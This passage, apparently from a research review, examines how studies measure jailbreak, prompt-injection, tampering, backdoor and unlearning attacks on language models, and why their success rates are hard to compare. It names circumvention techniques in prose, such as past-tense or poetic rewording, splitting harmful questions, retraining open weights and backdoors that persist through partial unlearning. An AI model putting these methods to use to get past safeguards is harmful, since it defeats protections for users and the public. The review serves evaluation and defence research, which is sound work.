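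Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues found several that would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading, including requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. Chu and colleagues had highlighted success rates above 80% on political activities for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. But that category consists of the ten requests described earlier, most of which are borderline.

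A common fault in the requests was asking whether the model could do something instead of asking it to do it. A model that answers "yes, tell me more about your campaign" has produced no campaign material. One request for material aimed at different groups never mentioned politics, and Llama 3 answered it as if it were about marketing. Chouldechova and colleagues don't call most of these requests harmless, partly because OpenAI's policy also banned "facilitating" such activities, which might include giving general advice.

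Success rates are also hard to compare across categories of request. If a model complies with 60% of requests about adult content and 20% about hate speech, its safeguards may be weaker on adult content, or the adult-content requests may be milder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If both sets of requests were random samples of what users really ask, comparing the rates would show how often each kind of harm occurs in use, but still not which safeguard is stronger.

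### Ordering what attackers know

The conditions of an attack include what the attacker knows, which the usual terms describe poorly. For attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, replace these terms with an ordering of the information an attacker may have. One piece of information dominates another if an attacker who has the first could efficiently work out the second. The model's parameters dominate its scores because an attacker can use them to calculate the scores for any input, and scores dominate labels because they show which label comes first. The exact architecture likewise dominates a list of possible architectures.

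Attackers can be ranked separately by what they know about the model, the data, the training process and the defence, but many can't be ranked against each other overall. For example, one attacker might be able to query the model for scores but have no data, while another has the training data and code but can't query the model. Neither could work out what the other knows, so a difference in their success rates can't show that one method makes better use of the same knowledge.

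Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected 83 papers, mostly on attacks published since 2022, and narrowed them to 20 for closer study. Many of the attacks could not be compared fairly. In three attacks on ImageNet classifiers, the attacker knew the training data, the training method and a list of possible architectures. The average success rates were 72%, 80% and 93%. But the first paper didn't state how large a change it allowed, the second allowed the attacker to replace 1,024 pixels completely, and the third allowed a small change to every pixel. The 93% rate may be due to a better attack, a more generous limit or both.

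Several papers also left out the classifier's error rate without an attack. An attacker gets credit for those errors too, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum propose the score

(error rate under attack)² − (error rate without attack)².

In one study, an attack raised the error rate of one defended ImageNet network from 47.1% to 74.3% and that of another from 37.4% to 69.6%. Subtracting the square of the original error rate from the square of the rate under attack gives scores of 0.331 and 0.344. By this measure, the attack did slightly more damage to the second network, although the error rate under attack was lower there. The choice to square the rates gives more weight to increases at high error rates. Raising the error rate from 0% to 30% scores 0.09, while raising it from 70% to 100% scores 0.51, and a defender might not agree that the second attack is over five times as good.

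One of the survey's own conclusions shows how hard it is to compare results coherently. Fenaux and Kerschbaum suggest that transfer attacks, which reuse inputs crafted to fool a substitute model, may be easier than people thought. On defended CIFAR-10 networks, they report an average success rate of 47.5% for a transfer attack and about 42% for two attacks that used the target's parameters. The five rates behind the first average have a mean of 42.5%, not 47.5%. More importantly, the two kinds of attack were tested on different networks. On the network by Mądry and colleagues, the transfer attack produced an error rate of only 21.6%, and the network already misclassified 12.9% of pictures without the attack.

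Most of the transfer attacks also relied on knowing how the target was trained, but their papers did not list this as an assumption.

### A common vocabulary

Vassilev and colleagues wrote the 2025 US taxonomy to give the field standard terms. It gives each attack an identifying number, so papers that use different names for the same attack can cite the same number.

Usage of the term "white-box" still varies. In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and a grey-box attacker as one who has the parameters but not the data. Six of the attack versions that Fenaux and Kerschbaum compared use the target's parameters, but only one of the six also uses its training data. Researchers commonly call all such attacks white-box, but the other five are grey-box under the taxonomy.

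Attack names can also be ambiguous. The taxonomy lists "prompt injection" under all four of its goals for generative systems, including misuse. "Indirect prompt injection", in which the instructions arrive in content such as a web page, is a separate entry that doesn't appear under misuse. A published "prompt injection success rate" could therefore refer to a user's jailbreak or to instructions hidden by a third party.

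Surveys also disagree on how to sort attacks. *Large Language Model Adversarial Landscape Through the Lens of Attack Objectives* (Wang, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four goals as the taxonomy. It lists five other surveys of attacks on language models, which sort them by risk, stage of the model's life, type of input, technique and part of the computer system. Sorting by goal helps a defender decide what to protect, but papers on two attacks that both count as misuse can still count successes in entirely different ways.

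### Four definitions of a successful jailbreak

Two surveys of jailbreaks written about a year apart show how definitions diverge even when they look alike. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, study guardrails, which are separate filters on a model's inputs or outputs. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, compare 13 attacks and five defences. The table sets their definitions beside the two already described:

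| Source | What counts as success | Attack space | Attempts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | The answer is undesirable under a stated criterion | Changes to the request or the model's settings, as the threat model allows | Any number, but the study must state it | Any judge, treated as an imperfect stand-in for the criterion |
| Wang, Ji and colleagues | The answer meets a harmful objective, and the guardrail lets it through | Any text | The best possible prompt in the definition; every attack query in the measured rate | A yes-or-no classifier that sees the answer and the objective |
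| Xu and colleagues | The answer fulfils the intent of the original request | Prompts only, with no retraining of the model and no writing the start of its answer | The share of all attempts | A yes-or-no function that sees the answer and a prompt |
| Nguyen and colleagues | At least one answer to the request passes the judge | Eight existing attacks | Up to a stated limit per request | Refusal phrases, a classifier or a rubric |

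Suppose a tester sends ten differently worded prompts for each of ten requests and gets one answer to each prompt. Two prompts succeed for each of five requests, and none succeed for the other five. The success rate is 10% of attempts, as Xu and colleagues count, but 50% of requests, as Nguyen and colleagues count. The definition by Wang, Ji and colleagues uses the highest probability of success that any prompt could reach. The tester can't determine that probability from these results, because they cover only ten prompts per request, each tried once.

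That survey's definition concerns the attacker's best prompt, but its experiments measure the share of attack queries that get through, which falls if someone adds weak attacks to the test. The survey also reports how often attacks pass the guardrail, whether or not the model then refuses them. If a guardrail lets 40 of 100 attacks through and the model refuses 30 of those, the guardrail's failure rate is 40% while the attack success rate is 10%. A developer who quotes the 10% figure for the guardrail credits it with the model's refusals.

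Xu and colleagues are inconsistent about what the judge is given. Their definition gives it the original harmful request, because a jailbreak may disguise the request so thoroughly that its intent is no longer visible. But their formula for the success rate gives it the disguised prompt. If an attack presents a harmful request as a programming exercise, a judge given the exercise instead of the original request might label a harmful answer harmless.

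Their results also show how much a success rate leaves out. By their count, 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys measured attacks by success rate alone. Across ten models released between 2023 and 2025, the attacks LLM-Adaptive and CodeAttacker succeeded 57.7% and 54.6% of the time. But in a test of token use on one of the models, LLM-Adaptive used about 444,000 tokens per goal and CodeAttacker about 900. LLM-Adaptive's success rate was 99% on one model and 0% on three others, so its average depends mainly on which models the researchers chose.

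Xu and colleagues define an attack's stability as the standard deviation of its success rates across different requests, with lower values meaning a more reliable attack. But the published values look like the spread of ten yes-or-no results for a single question. Under either calculation, an attack that never succeeds scores zero, the best possible value.

### What a study has to report

A reader can check whether two studies measured the same kind of quantity only if both say how they computed their rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the code they release. Their recommendations, together with those of Nguyen and colleagues and the gaps that Fenaux and Kerschbaum ran into, amount to the following list:

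- the success criterion, with rulings on borderline answers;
- the full set of requests, where they came from and why complying with each would be harmful;
- what the attacker knows about the model, data, training and defence, and which changes or actions the attacker may use;
- the model's version and settings, including the temperature and the maximum length of an answer;
- the number of attempts per request, the rule for stopping, and how the study combines attempts into one rate;
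- the judge, what it sees, and its error rates for each system and each attack;
- the success rate without an attack, using the same number of attempts; and
- the individual answers and verdicts.

Success rates are most useful when plotted against the number of attempts, with values at 1, 10 and 100, because companies differ in how many failures they allow before locking an attacker out.

### What a survey can't repair

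If the original researchers kept every answer, a later survey can correct some faults by applying a better judge, removing harmless requests or counting attempts differently. The published rate alone is not enough for this. As the temperature example showed, a single-answer rate of 20% is compatible with any rate from 20% to almost 100% after 49 attempts. Privacy researchers can sometimes use a proved reduction to turn a limit under one definition into a limit under another, but no general rule converts one jailbreak rate into another.

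Judge errors are also hard to correct for afterwards. The correction requires the judge's error rates, which few papers report. Many attacks also use a judge while they run, to choose the next prompt or to determine when to stop. A different judge would have led to different prompts, so rescoring the saved answers with that judge doesn't show what the attack would have achieved using it. If an attack stopped because the judge wrongly counted an answer as a success, nobody knows whether the next attempt would have worked.

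A survey can't provide results from experiments that nobody ran. Fenaux and Kerschbaum sometimes borrowed a classifier's ordinary error rate from another paper that used the same architecture, and marked the results as unreliable. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the saved data from earlier work didn't allow the comparisons they needed. Researchers may also be unable to rerun an attack once a company has withdrawn or changed the model.

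## Case studies of goals that resist definition

Success rates can be compared only if the attacker's goal is defined exactly. In *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the problems in language model research are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problems about classifiers. They support this with case studies of six research areas and ran no new experiments.

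A case study can refute a definition by showing one clear mismatch with the goal, but it can't show how common such mismatches are or that nobody will find a better definition. The six cases also aren't an independent sample of the field, since two of the four researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, took part in many of the retests that the paper cites. The paper's title claims more than six cases could establish, because when progress is hard to measure, a lack of progress is too. The text says only that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress".

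### Success, attack space and data

Rando and colleagues describe three difficulties of definition and judge which of them affect each area:

| Research area | Deciding success | Bounding the attack space | Delimiting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models meant to withstand retraining | Yes | Yes | No |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | No |
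| Membership inference | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unlearning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Success is easy to judge when attacking a classifier, which has one task and a list of right answers. A language model has no single task, and people disagree about which of its answers are harmful. Researchers therefore leave the decision to a judge, often another language model. The judge can make mistakes, and the test can become circular if the defence relies on a similar model. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers and the judge recognises 80 of them. If the defence filters out the same 80, the attack's measured success rate is zero even though 20 harmful answers got through.

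A definition of an attack on an image classifier must limit how the attacker can change the picture, because the correct label depends on the picture. If the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is right. A jailbreak aims for output that is forbidden whatever the prompt, so its goal doesn't imply any limit on prompts. But if every prompt is allowed, asking a model to repeat harmful text that the attacker has just typed in counts as a jailbreak. A definition could exclude this case by discounting what the attacker already had, much as relative security does for leaks.

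Data are hard to delimit because different texts can contain the same information. A model that never trained on a Harry Potter book may still describe its plot correctly because it trained on reviews and encyclopedia articles, so a correct description doesn't show that the book was in the training data.

Some ratings in the table are debatable. It lists deciding whether an attack succeeded as a difficulty for prompt injection, but according to the paper's own discussion, the goal is often clear, such as making an agent send an email. AgentDojo checks for such actions with a short program.

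### Forgetting a record

Unlearning has all three difficulties, but it began as a well-defined problem. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note that lawyers and researchers still debate how this right applies to trained models. A company could retrain its model without the person's records, but that is often too expensive. Unlearning methods try to get the same result more cheaply.

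*The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) restates the standard definition of unlearning. Let D be the training data and F the records to forget. Unlearning is exact if the resulting model has the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch on D without F. A common approximate version applies the inequality from differential privacy to the unlearned model and a retrained one, in both directions, which limits how well anyone can tell the two apart.

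For some simple models, a developer can meet the exact definition cheaply. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, study models that describe each input with features fixed in advance and use the training data only to fit the final weights. With one feature x and a target y, the fitted weight is

w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ),

where λ is a constant that keeps the weight small. Take three records (x, y) of (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), with λ = 1. The weight is 29/15, or 1.93. To delete the last record, the developer subtracts 21 from the top and 9 from the bottom, which gives 8/6, or 1.33. Training on the first two records alone gives the same weight.

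The full method also chooses λ from a list and has the model label extra data. A deletion could change these choices, so the method rechecks the ones that were close. It matched retraining, apart from rounding errors, in all 2,400 deletion requests that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried. Its accuracy was only 49% on CIFAR-10 with hand-designed features. Features from a large pre-trained network raised it to 98%, but the guarantee doesn't cover that network's training data.

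Even exact deletion can reveal who asked for it. An attacker who compared the models before and after a deletion could pick out the deleted records with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.98.

Other models don't keep enough information to delete an example with little computation. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves this for support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class. For instance, with a negative example at 0 and positive examples at 4 and 6, the boundary is at 2. It is also at 2 if the positive examples are at 4 and 10. Deleting the example at 4 should move the boundary to 3 in the first case and 5 in the second, but an unlearning method given only the model and the deleted record can't distinguish the two cases.

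Developers train language models in stages, and the order of those stages causes a further problem for unlearning. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) study methods that use only the records to be forgotten, usually by adjusting the weights to make the model worse at predicting them. They prove for a type of linear model that if two models learned the same data in different orders, the gap between their predictions grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps. The two models therefore can't both end up close to the same retrained model. In experiments with language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, the effect of unlearning on mathematics scores also depended heavily on the order of training. The proof doesn't apply to methods that also use the remaining data, or that prepare for deletions during training as Bhattacharjee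 and colleagues do.

Checking whether a deletion worked is also difficult. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no test of a model's outputs can show that the information is gone. They attach the original model's hidden features to any unlearned model through connections of weight zero. The outputs stay the same for every input, but anyone who can read the hidden layers can recover whatever those features contained. Under the approximate definition, Yoon and colleagues allow models to be compared by either weights or behaviour, and this model could pass on behaviour but fail on weights.

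### Forgetting a concept

Developers often want a model to forget a topic instead of particular records. Yoon and colleagues ask what it would mean to forget Stephen King, which might cover facts about his life, his books, quotations from them or film adaptations. "Dangerous biology" has the same problem, and the model should also stay useful for ordinary biology and virology. No set of records defines either topic, so there is no forget set F to leave out of training and no retrained model to compare with.

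Researchers usually construct a set. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), a request to forget a person or thing typically becomes a request to forget a collection of related texts. Many methods then minimise a surrogate objective, which *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) writes as

L_forget + λ · L_retain.

The first term rewards forgetting the collected texts, and the second rewards good performance on the rest. Whoever collects the texts and sets λ decides how much related knowledge the model keeps.

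O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, drew such a boundary before training. They made a list of keywords from 24,453 biology papers in an existing collection, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. Their strong filter removed every flagged document. In the last stage of training, their weak filter had a classifier review the flagged documents, which reduced the share removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. The two filters are in effect two definitions of dangerous biology, and the strong filter's definition is nearly twice as broad.

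The measure of success was a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge related to the dangerous kind. The filtered models did poorly on it and showed no loss of unrelated abilities, but they could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. These models fully meet the definition for records, since the removed documents never influenced them. Whether they meet the goal for the concept depends on whether an attacker can find the information elsewhere.

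A model can also satisfy the definition for records without achieving the definition's purpose. In another experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, an attacker had planted a backdoor in an image classifier with poisoned pictures, and the defender knew only 10% of them. Retraining without the known pictures made the model forget them exactly, but the attack still worked 76 to 100% of the time because the model still learned the backdoor from the other 90%. Editing one layer of the network lowered the rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but the trigger remained in earlier layers and worked again after one to ten steps of further training.

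A developer who mainly wants the model to keep quiet can define that directly. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) requires that, for every query x and every piece of target knowledge k,

Pr[answer ∈ Y(k) given x] ≤ ε,

while the model's general ability stays about the same. Y(k) is the set of answers that reveal k. The formula is exact, but someone still has to decide what belongs in Y(k). If k is the fact that Paris is the capital of France, Yoon and colleagues ask whether the model may say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

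Yoon and colleagues propose using "unlearning" only for the deletion of specified records, and terms such as "suppression" or "editing" for other goals. The distinction affects how to interpret a benchmark. TOFU tests whether a model has forgotten specified records by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one. WMDP, the source of the biology test above, gives better scores for lower accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects. A model that refuses every such question does very well on WMDP, but a retrained model might still answer some of them using what it learned from other sources. Yoon and colleagues accept that retraining a leading model is usually infeasible, and ask researchers to state what they used instead.

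### Models meant to withstand retraining

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, an attacker can change them. Some developers try to build models that stay safe even after such changes. The attack space for this goal includes every way of retraining the model. Allowing retraining would make no sense for an image classifier, because the attacker could train it to give wrong answers.

Researchers disagree about whether a successful attack must preserve the model's general abilities. Rando and colleagues say it doesn't need to, as long as the model reveals the harmful information. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts only attacks that lower the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10%. Without that limit, the attack that made one model most compliant also cut its test score from 59% to 18%. A model damaged this much may agree to requests it can no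 longer help with.

Even with the limit, Hossain and colleagues found a successful attack on each of the 21 models they tested. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's 0-to-1 scale. One of the defences, TAR, trains a model against simulated retraining attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, had concluded that progress on the problem was "tractable". In the retest, TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format.

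In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined 15 defences and found that each was built around a limited attacker, such as one who retrains the model only briefly. They tested six of the defences on four models by continuing the same attack for longer. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on the same scale. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's abilities.

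The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data did better, resisting up to 10,000 steps of retraining on text about the removed subject. But the number of steps is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A claim that a model resists attackers with a stated budget would be easier to interpret.

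### The case for smaller problems

Rando and colleagues want researchers to state in each paper whether they are studying a real security weakness or aiming for scientific understanding. Research on real weaknesses can use a loosely defined goal if the harm is clear. For scientific understanding, they recommend small, formal problems, such as the problem of tiny changes to images. One possible example is a jailbreak in which the attacker may add only a prefix of fixed length.

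Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar view in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* and made more specific recommendations. They advise researchers to test one type of harm at a time, starting with types that are easy to detect, such as slurs, and to prefer open models and shared leaderboards. They also want companies to keep fixed versions of their models available for research. Finally, they suggest scoring attacks on simple substitute goals. For example, a developer could train a model to reveal a key only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Testers can then measure success exactly, and because they know a successful prompt exists, they can attribute a failed search to a weak attack.

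That inference also requires the designers of such a test to choose a trigger that a good search could find. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoor has many triggers, but no efficient search can find one without the secret key.

Another substitute they suggested was the probability that the model starts with a phrase of agreement, but Zhu and colleagues found in their experiments that this measure was unreliable. An attack could rank higher on a leaderboard based on it without becoming more dangerous.

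Schwinn and colleagues also expected that few outsiders would retest defences for language models, because of the cost. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 such defences later the same year, and the work on retraining attacks added more retests in 2026.

Some formal problems from 2026 support the recommendation. Dongol's relative security gives prompt injection an exact definition and proofs, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues do the same for deletion. Both succeed by narrowing the system, Dongol to agents with a fixed plan and Bhattacharjee and colleagues to models with fixed features. A formula alone achieves less. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's robustness as 1 minus the highest risk that any permitted attack can cause, but anyone using this definition still has to decide which attacks are permitted and how to measure the risk, which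 are two of the original difficulties.

### Objections

Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views, including that the new problems are harder because researchers have finally taken on real attackers, who don't respect artificial bounds. Gilmer and colleagues' search for a product threatened by tiny changes to pictures supports this view. Schwinn and colleagues concede that simplified tests can miss real weaknesses. Their example is an attack, found by people rather than an automated search, that got past most leading models just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

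A goal can be defined exactly even if the attacker is unbounded. Dongol's fence theorem holds for any injected text, and participants in Anthropic's bounty could use any prompt to try to get answers to ten fixed questions. This suggests that researchers should put more effort into defining success than into bounding the attacker.

It may also be easier to stop a model from producing certain output than to make a classifier always right. A classifier has to recognise guacamole in pictures of guacamole and never in pictures of cats, whereas a safe model only has to avoid the forbidden output, whatever the prompt. Blocking output works well when the forbidden output is a known string, as it was for the program that checked replies for a secret. Harmful knowledge is harder to block because it can be worded in many ways, and an attacker can split a harmful question into harmless ones. A model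 that refuses everything also meets the goal, so a defence has to pass a usefulness test too.

Others argue that no single defence needs to be perfect if a company uses several. If an attack gets past each of two layers 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, it gets past both only 1% of the time. But the failures may not be independent if an attacker designs one attack for both layers. The best evidence for layers is Anthropic's later system, which combined several checks. Testers found no universal jailbreak for it. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences separately, so their results don't rule out that a combination would hold. The evidence is less encouraging for models with published weights. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtered training data with circuit breakers, and each made up for some of the other's weaknesses. However, no combination withstood an attacker who both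 retrained the model and supplied the missing information in the prompt. Rando and colleagues add that outsiders can't properly test a complex system whose design is secret.

The last objection is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) reports that most leading models now refuse a large share of attacks, but that success rates are high when the attacker rewrites requests in literary forms such as poetry. Rando and colleagues accept that average resistance may have improved, but say that resistance to the worst attacks has hardly changed. Both can be true of the same model because an attacker who rarely succeeds on a single attempt can keep trying.
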